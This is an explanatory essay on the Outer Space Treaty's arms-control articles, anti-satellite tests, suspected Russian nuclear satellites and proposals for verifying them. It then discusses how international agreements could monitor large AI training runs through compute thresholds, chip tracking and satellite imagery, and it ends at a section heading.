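The United Nations (2002) prints the treaty's 17 articles and the agreements that followed. Seven of the articles are the most relevant to what a state can expect from others.

Article II bars states from acquiring any part of space, the Moon or another celestial body by claiming, using or occupying it. In the 1960s this meant that the loser of the race to the Moon would not be shut out. The article does not mention minerals. Since 2015 US law has allowed citizens to own resources they extract in space. Inside Science's *To Boldly Go Where No Treaty Had Gone Before* (2017) reports that some critics consider this a violation. The US government replies that states may not own territory in space but people may own what they have removed from it.

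Article IV contains the arms control, and its rules for orbit are much looser than its rules for the Moon.

| Activity | In orbit | On the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Testing conventional weapons | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Research by military personnel | Allowed | Allowed |

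Spy satellites remain legal, and so do missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. India's delegation called the treaty's failure to cover conventional weapons "disastrous".

Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, even when a company carries them out. The state must authorise the company's activities and supervise them continuously. The Soviet Union had wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to protect its companies, some of which were planning communications satellites. Under the compromise, a government worried about a foreign company's satellite can complain to the company's government, which cannot disclaim responsibility. The treaty does not specify how strict the supervision must be.

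Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility is liable for damage the object causes to other parties to the treaty. If one country pays another to launch its satellite from a third country's territory, all three are liable. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching states must pay if a satellite falls on a house, even if they weren't careless, but if it hits another country's satellite in orbit, they pay only if they were at fault. If diplomacy doesn't settle a claim within a year, either side can have a three-member commission set up, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

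Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause "harmful interference" with others' peaceful activities must consult other states first. A state that fears harm from another's plans may request consultation. If this rule had existed in 1962, the United States would have had to discuss the radiation from Starfish Prime with other countries before the test. But the state planning an activity decides for itself whether harm is likely, and it doesn't need other states' consent. The treaty also does not define "harmful interference."

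The United States wanted countries to report all their space activities to the UN Secretary-General, but the Soviet draft did not mention reporting. In the resulting Article XI, countries agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Under this wording, a government can withhold a great deal, including the purpose of a spy satellite.

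Article XII opens all stations and vehicles on the Moon to visits by other parties, "on a basis of reciprocity" and with reasonable notice. US negotiators had asked for full access at all times. They feared the Soviet Union might use the reciprocity clause to bar visits to its own bases by declining to visit anyone else's. They accepted the wording because they believed any such evasion would be obvious. In return, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any country allowing one party to track satellites from its territory allow all parties to do so. The article does not apply to satellites in orbit, where a hidden nuclear weapon would matter most.

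### The Registration Convention

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, turned part of Article XI into a firm duty. Each launching state must keep a register of the objects it puts into orbit or beyond and report them to the United Nations, whose own register is open to anyone. The report, due "as soon as practicable", must give the names of the launching states, an identifying number or name, the date and place of launch, the object's "general function" and its basic orbit. The orbital details are the time the object takes to go round once, the tilt of its path relative to the equator, and its highest and lowest points.

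A government whose radar detects an unfamiliar satellite can compare its orbit with the register to find out which state to ask about it. A missing entry is also a reason to ask questions. The Registration Convention works like a confidence-building measure, but it is legally binding. It does not require states to give notice before a launch. A state can describe a military satellite's function in a few vague words, and no one inspects the satellite to check the description.

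### Why the powers accepted a ban without inspectors

Both governments could observe a good deal without inspectors. An internal US memo of February 1967, quoted by The Space Review, expressed "very high confidence" in detecting launches and said satellites in low orbits were very easy to find. The United States also had Vela satellites, which could detect nuclear explosions in space.

It could not see what a satellite carried. The same memo acknowledged that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but warned that the United States could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. The Air Force had planned a spacecraft to fly close to other satellites, perhaps with radiation detectors, but it never flew.

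Officials concluded that this was good enough because Soviet missiles could already reach the United States, so a few hidden bombs in orbit would not change the military balance. An orbital force large enough to change it would need many satellites and a great deal of support on the ground. Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance told senators that the Soviet Union could orbit a small number of weapons undetected, but that this would not pose a significant threat.

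Suppose US intelligence had only a 5 percent chance of exposing each disguised bomb. Its chance of exposing at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, for 20 bombs and more than 99 percent for 100. This assumes that each satellite gives a separate chance of detection. If one disguise worked perfectly on every satellite, hiding 100 bombs in orbit would be no riskier than hiding one, and US intelligence would have to find the factories and crews instead.

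Both sides also worried that inspections would expose military secrets. The United States kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office secret until 1992, and the Pentagon feared that inspectors would learn about its spy satellites. In 1966 US negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Soviet leaders had resisted inspections in the test-ban talks partly because inspectors might discover how weak the country's nuclear forces were.

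The United States gave up its usual demand for inspections, and both countries gave up the option of keeping nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union also stopped objecting to spy satellites in 1963. Buono attributes this to the growing usefulness of Soviet satellites and to Moscow's gradual realisation that secrecy had led Americans to overestimate Soviet strength, as in the missile gap. The CIA had feared that Moscow would demand a ban on spy satellites in exchange for a ban on bombs in orbit. With that danger gone, each side could keep using satellites to count the other's missiles on the ground, which probably made the rivalry more predictable than any inspection in orbit would have.

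US lawyers also argued that nothing in the treaty stopped a spacecraft from approaching a suspicious satellite to look at it, provided it did not interfere with peaceful activities. The treaty still has no verification mechanism of its own, a gap that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) describes as increasingly concerning.

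### The Soviet orbital missile

Two days before it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union carried out the first fully successful test of a weapon that US officials called the fractional orbital bombardment system. A large missile would put a warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit. A rocket would then slow the warhead before it completed an orbit, so that it fell on its target.

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,000 kilometres or more, and US radars in Alaska, Greenland and England covered the route over the North Pole. The orbital missile could fly at an altitude of only 200 kilometres and approach from the south, which those radars did not cover. Even a radar in the right place would have detected it late. Because the Earth curves, a radar on the ground can detect an object 1,000 kilometres up from as far as 3,400 kilometres away, but an object 200 kilometres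 up from only about 1,600. A warhead in orbit covers 1,600 kilometres in about three and a half minutes, while the existing radars gave roughly 15 minutes' warning.

McNamara, still Secretary of Defense, announced the tests on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty entered into force. He said the tests did not violate it because the vehicles carried no nuclear warheads and came down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty did not forbid developing such weapons.

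McNamara's first reason, the absence of warheads, was enough, since Article IV covers only objects that carry weapons of mass destruction. He was right about the facts, as the Soviet Union kept the warheads in separate storage until 1972. His second reason, that the weapon would not complete a full orbit, was weaker. The treaty forbids states to "place in orbit" any such object, and State Department officials, who had received no warning of the announcement, argued internally that the text does not require a full orbit.

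The White House overruled them. The State Department then went further than McNamara and said that even a test with a live warhead would have been lawful, because the treaty was aimed at weapons that stay in orbit. Earlier that year, the department had applied the same standard to the United States. After a newspaper reported Pentagon plans for nuclear-armed satellites that would shoot down missiles, the legal adviser's office concluded that such satellites would violate the treaty because they would remain in space.

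The Space Review attributes the lenient reading more to Johnson's need for Soviet help with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then under negotiation, than to the text of the Outer Space Treaty. Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, also warned that accusations the government could not prove would discredit the space treaty. McNamara could be calm because he thought the weapon was less accurate than ordinary missiles, and the United States was about to deploy a new radar that could detect objects beyond the horizon.

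The episode left a fairly clear distinction between weapons that stay in orbit and weapons that only pass through it, but the United States made that distinction after the tests, when it had other reasons to be lenient. A state could still build, test and deploy a weapon designed to evade its rival's warning system. The Soviet Union stopped testing the missile in 1971 and never put a warhead in orbit, but the treaty may not have been the reason. Buono cites a 1991 report by the Russian missile forces suggesting that the system lost its purpose because the United States had no effective missile defence for it to evade.

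Russia and China have since returned to the idea. In 2018 Russia showed a video of a new missile, the Sarmat, attacking by the southern route, and the US government did not allege a violation of the space treaty. China has invested in an orbital bombardment system to get past future US missile defences, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025).

### Did the treaty ban only what nobody wanted?

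Many critics in 1967 thought the treaty had little practical value. The *Chicago Tribune* saw "nothing to gain" from a military base on the Moon, and the *New York Times* considered the treaty's benefits more psychological than practical. The historian Walter McDougall later called it "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. Bombs in orbit would have cost more than missiles on the ground and been less accurate. In a 2020 US State Department paper, reprinted by New Paradigms Forum as *Arms Control in Outer Space*, Christopher Ford credits the treaty with setting a global baseline for conduct but notes that it hardly addressed military rivalry in space that did not involve weapons of mass destruction.

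But some people did want the banned weapons. In 1958 two Air Force generals pressed for research on bombing from orbit. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs argued that orbital weapons might soon rival other missiles and that a ban without inspections would let the Soviet Union develop them in secret. In 1963 Pentagon officials tried to word the UN resolution so that the United States could still orbit nuclear weapons to attack satellites. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that such a reading would defeat the resolution's purpose. Even the arms control theorist Schelling argued that bombs in orbit might make war less likely if they made a surprise attack less likely to succeed. He accused opponents who rejected them without considering this of "intellectual laziness".

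The US government's position resembled a trust dilemma. Gilpatric said the United States had no wish to put bombs in orbit but would do so if the Soviet Union did. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the president, feared a "grim game" in which each side would build weapons to attack the other's satellites and then more weapons to protect its own. If both countries saw little military value in such a race, even an unverified promise could help, though it would not have helped with a weapon that gave a large advantage to whoever built it in secret.

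General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made a similar case to the Senate. Quoting a Senate committee report, he spoke of reducing threats to peace by "stabilizing expectation and demands in the frontier areas of modern technology". He also thought world opinion would restrain a government considering a violation. But he did not want to rely on stable expectations or world opinion, and he expected the United States to expand its satellite reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance.

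Lawyers had disagreed since before the first satellite about whether it was wise to settle the rules so early. Chester Ward, the US Navy's top lawyer, argued in 1957 that writing space law without knowing how spacecraft would perform was like writing a highway code without knowing what cars could do. Supporters of early rules pointed to the atomic bomb, which governments had failed to bring under international control in the 1940s before an arms race began. The dispute over the Soviet missile partly supports Ward's concern, since the negotiators had not defined what it meant to place a weapon in orbit. But if they had waited until such missiles were in service, the Soviet Union would have had a working weapon to protect, and it would probably have been harder to agree on a clear definition.

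## Anti-satellite tests and suspected weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty sets out general principles and leaves each government to apply them to its own conduct. Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles, and anyone with a good radar could see the results, but the treaty does not make clear whether those countries had to consult others first. The United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for orbit. The treaty clearly forbids stationing one there, but other governments cannot see what a Russian satellite carries.

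### Four destroyed satellites

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with direct-ascent missiles, which fly straight up to their targets without going into orbit. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) lists the United States in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Tracked pieces of debris | Notice |
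|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,500 | None; China confirmed the test 12 days later |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 170 | Public announcement six days ahead |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 | A warning to avoid the area, with no mention of a satellite |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | No announcement; Russia confirmed the test the next day |

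Debris created at a low altitude falls fairly soon because the thin upper air slows it down. The tracked pieces from the US and Indian tests came down within a few years, but more than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test were still in orbit after 18 years, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. That is roughly 9 percent of the catalogued objects in orbit besides satellites, which Huber counts at about 28,000. Debris from the Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing* reports that the station later had to fire its thrusters because of the same debris.

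Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty did little to prevent anti-satellite tests, because each state judges for itself whether its plans could cause harmful interference and so require consultation. In 2008 US officials said that their plan to shoot down a failed US satellite did not meet the standard for consultation, but that they wanted to keep other countries informed. China and Russia, whose tests created far more debris, did not consult anyone in advance. Other states can't request consultation before a test if they learn of it only when the debris appears.

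The rules on compensation do not discourage such tests either. Claims for damage in orbit require proof of fault, which is essentially impossible because governments have never agreed on a standard of care for space (Sandler, 2025, *Governing Outer Space*).

### The US pledge of 2022

For years Russia and China promoted a treaty against weapons in space. The United States opposed their draft but offered no alternative, and was often on the defensive at the United Nations, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. Space weapons are hard to define because a satellite that can grab another to repair it can also disable it. The United States and its allies therefore began to discuss which behaviour was responsible instead of which objects were weapons.

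On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the Biden administration promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests. No other country had made such a declaration (Kimball, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022). Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea joined by October (Arms Control Association, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). By 2023, 34 countries had followed the United States, but none had ever destroyed a satellite. China, Russia and India had not joined.

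In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution, objecting that it would let the United States keep a weapon it had already tested. India abstained.

The United States gave up little by making the pledge. States remain free to build anti-satellite missiles, to practise by firing them at an empty point in space, and to attack satellites by other means, such as lasers. But the pledge is easy to monitor, because a destructive test produces debris that other countries can track without inspectors. In this respect it resembles the Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

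The most recent destructive test on Huber's list is Russia's in 2021. It's too early to credit the pledge for the lack of tests since then, because no country destroyed a satellite between 2008 and 2019 either, when there was no pledge.

### Cosmos 2553 and the veto of 2024

A missile destroys one satellite at a time, which makes it a poor weapon against a constellation such as SpaceX's Starlink. Starlink had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026 and would keep working if it lost some. A nuclear explosion could disable thousands at once.

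*Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic. Satellites would pass repeatedly through a belt of trapped electrons, as they did after Starfish Prime. About 98 percent of the modelled satellites failed within a week. With satellites that could tolerate three times as much radiation, 97 percent still failed within two weeks. The dead satellites could no longer steer, so about 20 collisions would follow within two years. These effects are hard to predict, and the experts cited in Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) expect about a third of low-orbit satellites to fail in the first hours or days, with more damage later.

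Russia might want such a weapon because Western armed forces rely on satellites more than Russia's do. Soviet and Russian planners have regarded destroying US satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war, according to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026).

In early 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which unnamed officials described as nuclear. Suspicion centred on Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022. It orbits at an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres, where the only other satellites known to be nearby are 11 dead ones, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

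Russia said the satellite was testing equipment under radiation. The US government did not believe this because, according to SWP (2025), officials thought the radiation in that orbit was very high but not high enough to justify the tests Russia described. The satellite's purpose could not be determined from its orbit alone. Independent analysts told Breaking Defense that the orbit would suit a radar satellite, but possibly also preparations for a nuclear weapon.

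SWP describes a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon, although US media reported that it carried a dummy warhead. A dummy would not break the treaty, just as the Soviet tests of an orbital missile without warheads did not. By December 2024 the satellite was tumbling and had probably stopped working, according to radar data cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025).

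President Vladimir Putin denied the US allegation. On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. US diplomats asked why a country that was obeying the rule would refuse to reaffirm it. Russia replied that the resolution should have covered all weapons in space. In May the Council rejected a Russian draft that did so.

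The veto is weak evidence of a secret weapon. Russia had demanded a broader ban for years, and it had reason to block a resolution designed to embarrass it, whether or not the allegation was true.

### The reports about Sputnik-S

In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency published its assessment that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services believed a fully built nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S had been in storage near Moscow for several years. According to the reports, the services had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, or by early January 2027.

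Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, compared the German accounts and found that they disagree, variously stating that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. None gives the analysts' level of confidence. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the warning is about what Russia can do or what it has decided to do. US estimators struggled with the same distinction during the missile gap.

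The Russian embassy in Berlin called the accusations unfounded and "part of a propaganda campaign". The German government would not confirm the reports but said it took them very seriously. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) quotes William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, who thinks German warnings earlier in the year were an attempt to dissuade Russia through exposure. He adds that an explosion would probably also destroy the satellites of Russia and its partners, including China.

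Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, considers the evidence "extremely thin". In *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026), he says the United States eventually accepted that Cosmos 2553 carried nothing nuclear. He also argues that a country wanting to set off a bomb in space would not need to keep it in orbit.

Podvig is right that a missile launched from the ground could do the same damage. But Huber suggests that a country might prefer a weapon already in orbit if it feared that its rival's defences would stop a missile. Experts at a Geneva meeting in May 2026, co-organised by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said that a weapon in orbit would shorten warning times and might tempt either side to strike first in a crisis.

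Even if the German reports are correct, Russia has not broken Article IV by building the satellite and storing it on the ground. The violation would begin when the satellite reached orbit, and US intelligence believes there would then be virtually no effective way to counter it. Governments that wait for a proven violation will therefore be too late to prevent the deployment. A representative of the German military has already proposed developing ways to neutralise hostile satellites. Russia could see this as a threat to its ordinary satellites and respond by developing its own.

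### What evidence could settle the case

The best time to check a satellite is before launch, when inspectors could hold a radiation detector next to it. The Geneva experts discussed routine inspections at launch sites and challenge inspections, which a suspicious state could demand. The treaty does not oblige Russia to accept either. Article X lets states ask to observe launches, but Porteous notes that this depends on voluntary agreements between the countries involved.

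After launch, a second satellite could approach the suspect satellite and look for radiation. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, worked out how this might have been done for Cosmos 2553. Its orbit passes through a belt of fast protons. These protons knock many neutrons out of a heavy metal such as uranium, but very few out of the aluminium in an ordinary satellite.

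By Danagoulian's figures, a thermonuclear weapon in that orbit would emit about 15 billion neutrons an hour. At a distance of 4 kilometres, about seven an hour would hit a detector 30 centimetres square. The detector would record one in 240 of those, or about one every 35 hours. In a little over a week it would record five on average, and the chance of recording at least one would be more than 99 percent (1 − e⁻⁵). At half the distance, reaching the same chance would take a quarter of the time.

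The chance of a false alarm would be at most 1.1 percent, but whether a detection convinced a government would depend on what it believed beforehand. The figures below assume the maximum rate.

| Belief that the satellite carries a bomb, before the test | After one detection |
|---|---|
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% |

A second, independent detection would raise the 48 percent figure to about 99 percent. Even repeated detections could have an innocent source, because lead and tungsten also give off neutrons. A negative result would not rule out a weapon, because shielding might hide it, and Danagoulian's main calculation assumes no shielding.

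The inspecting country would also need to get close without starting a crisis. Danagoulian lists several cases in which US and Russian satellites came within about 4 to 12 kilometres of foreign ones without causing a serious political crisis, but none was an open attempt to prove that a rival had put a bomb in orbit. The Geneva experts thought that inspections without consent could lead to escalation, and some warned that Russia would call a US finding rigged. They suggested sharing the technology or the data with neutral countries, which could reach their own conclusions.

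Huber considers the harder problem of finding a warhead hidden among the thousands of satellites in a constellation like Starlink. Inspector satellites would aim a weak beam of high-energy photons at each target, which would make any uranium or plutonium release neutrons. It would take 69 inspector satellites, flying alongside their targets, to check all 7,852 satellites within five years with a 90 percent chance of detecting a single warhead.

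Checking a random tenth of the satellites would take only 17. Each hidden warhead would then have a 10 percent chance of being on a chosen satellite and, if it was, a 90 percent chance of being detected, which gives a 9 percent chance of detection overall. If a state hid five warheads, Huber puts the chance that at least one would be found at 37 percent.

The constellation's owner and its government would have to agree to the beam and the close approaches. Huber argues that any future system must cover large commercial constellations, because Chinese military analysts consider Starlink a military system. The United States would therefore have to accept inspections too. Both proposals rest on computer simulations, and Huber's laser would need further development before it could fly.

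### The 2013 expert report and the UN talks

Governments have already agreed in principle on simpler steps. In 2013 a UN group of experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, unanimously recommended voluntary confidence-building measures for space. Governments would exchange information on their space policies and military space spending. They would give notice of launches, risky manoeuvres and dangerous re-entries, and could invite foreign experts to their launch sites. A government that thought it had to destroy a satellite would tell the states that might be affected, and would destroy it at a low enough altitude for the debris to fall out of orbit soon.

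A Russian diplomat chaired the group, but eight years later Russia destroyed a satellite at an altitude of 480 kilometres without announcing it beforehand. Some participants in the Geneva meeting observed that experts had already recommended such openness by consensus, but that states had not implemented it. The recommended measures would also have done little to resolve the dispute over Cosmos 2553, since a visitor to a launch site does not necessarily see inside the satellite.

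Talks on binding rules have moved slowly. Russia and China still want a treaty against placing weapons in space, while the United States and its allies have concentrated on how states behave there. According to the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025), a later UN expert group studied what a binding agreement might contain and adopted its report by consensus. The report did not commit states to anything. A working group open to all UN members is due to continue the discussion until 2028.

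### Whether to build on the treaty

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves* that the space institutions of the Cold War "no longer effectively serve their intended functions". The treaty has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes conclusively. It was written when very few countries could launch satellites, and it relies on goodwill that they think is disappearing. They compare it to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. They want the law to recognise space as an environment with value of its own, and governments to consider environmental effects before licensing a launch.

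The two disputes support much of this diagnosis. No body could rule on whether China or Russia should have consulted others, and none can examine a suspicious satellite. But the proposed remedy would face the same obstacle, because a government that ignores the rule on "harmful interference" could also ignore a duty to protect the space environment. The treaty's original bargain relied partly on the assumption that a few hidden bombs in orbit would not change the military balance. That assumption is weaker today because a single explosion could disable most satellites in low orbit.

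Barentine and Venkatesan want to keep the treaty, which they call "our best option to date". Sandler proposes to build on it through regular meetings of its parties, like those held under the UN climate agreements. The parties could agree on what the treaty's terms mean without amending it, so the US Senate would not have to approve each change. They might decide, for example, that creating long-lived debris counts as harmful interference. This would make it harder for a government to claim it saw no need to consult.

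Such a meeting would still need the agreement of the countries whose conduct is in dispute. Sandler answers that governments can settle one term at a time, whereas a new treaty requires them to agree on everything at once. That could help with anti-satellite tests, where the main problem is that a rule is undefined. It would help much less with Sputnik-S, where the meaning of the ban is clear but other governments lack access to the satellite. Most participants in the Geneva meeting thought reopening the treaty was unrealistic and favoured pooling satellite-tracking data from governments and companies. Tracking can show where a satellite is and how it moves, but not what it carries.

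## Declaring and monitoring large AI training runs

The closest counterpart in AI to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a training run falls under a rule. Domestic law already uses such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, both rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and neither set up an independent technical way to check them.

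Rivals would need a way to declare and monitor large AI training runs. The United States and China have no agreement for doing this, but Daley has worked out what one might contain.

### Daley's model agreement

Each country would have to declare in advance, and open to monitoring, any training run above an agreed amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports from these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If they did not match, it would ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond. Responses could escalate from more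 inspections to suspending the other country's access to markets.

The agreement would still let either country train a model of any size, so it works like a confidence-building measure, although it is binding and includes verification. Daley calls it a "reference case" for studying the problem, not a design to put into practice. A real agreement would need the help of other countries that host chips and cloud services.

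Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The same is true of the checks in Daley's agreement.

| Check | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Public estimates of who owns the chips | A registry that both governments accept |
| Chip location | Demonstrations on Nvidia chips | Chips secure enough to resist a state |
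| Power and satellite data | Public tracking of large sites | A way to see what the chips are computing |
| Logs | Cloud companies' billing records | Tamper-evident records that a rival can check |
| Chips that attest to their use | Security features on some chips | A working prototype that counts operations securely |
| Inspection | Methods that need no new technology | An agreement to allow it |
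| Joint technical body | Proposals | The body itself |

### The arithmetic of a threshold

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run actually uses, and the time it takes. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the run uses 40 percent of that speed. It lasts 90 days of 86,400 seconds each:

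100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It estimates that a later model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. It also finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The example is therefore probably modest by late-2026 standards.

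A developer with half the chips would need 180 days to do the same total computation. A smaller site is harder to detect, but the longer run gives other countries more time to notice it. The delay is also a disadvantage for the developer, because better chips and methods appear while the run is still going.

The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to cross three possible thresholds, assuming the same speed and rate of use. The power figures are based on the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts.

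| Chips at the site | Power | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The limit determines how small a data centre the monitors must be able to find. A limit of 10²⁶ mostly concerns very large sites, because a site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to cross it. The same site would cross 10²⁴ in a month.

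Several sites can also train one model together. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would reach 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the connections between them did not slow the work, and no site would draw more than about 10 megawatts. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, but an agreement would still have to add up the compute of every site that contributes to a run, which requires knowing what each site is doing.

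### Counting the chips

An inventory of chips limits how much undeclared computing a country could do. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million, ten times as many as in the example above. Small companies probably own many of these, so the figure is an upper limit rather than evidence of a hidden site. Still, public estimates alone cannot rule out a large undeclared run. They are also only beginning to cover how companies use their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading developers.

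New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors could record each one at the factory and follow it to a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Only three companies produce the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Huawei designs its own AI chips, so a joint inventory would have to cover Chinese production as well.

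For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart propose that operators report which chips they own and where they are, and that inspectors check a sample. They rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because chips come from few places and a state can hide a building more easily than a whole supply chain.

Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking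 Problem* that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a well-resourced state.

The US Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify the location of advanced chips through signals, inspections or company statements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a congressman quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. In mid-November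 the Senate was still considering adding the bill to its annual defence bill. The bill is meant to stop chip smuggling to China, so it would not give either government an inventory of the other's chips, but it would test the technology on a large scale.

### Power and satellite images

Satellites and other national technical means can detect a large data centre without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses commercial images to follow the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025 coloured blurs appeared on one building's cooling tower fans, a sign that the fans were turning and the building was in use. By August 2026 three buildings were running. Epoch AI estimates that they draw 170 megawatts and match the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. It expects the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028.

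The images do not show which chips are inside, so the estimate also relies on company statements, the supply of Huawei chips and a model that calculates power from cooling equipment. At the rate assumed above, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Outsiders could see the site being prepared some 20 months before its first building opened, but they cannot tell whether its chips are training one large model, training many small ones or answering users' questions.

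By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 mostly large sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Satellites become much less useful for finding sites below about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A 10-megawatt data centre needs rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled machines as a hotel or hospital, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits into a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

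Electricity records could help, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has counted 137 of them, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Foreign monitors would also need the local power company's records. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead monitors to mistake other work for AI training.

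### Accounting for the computing time

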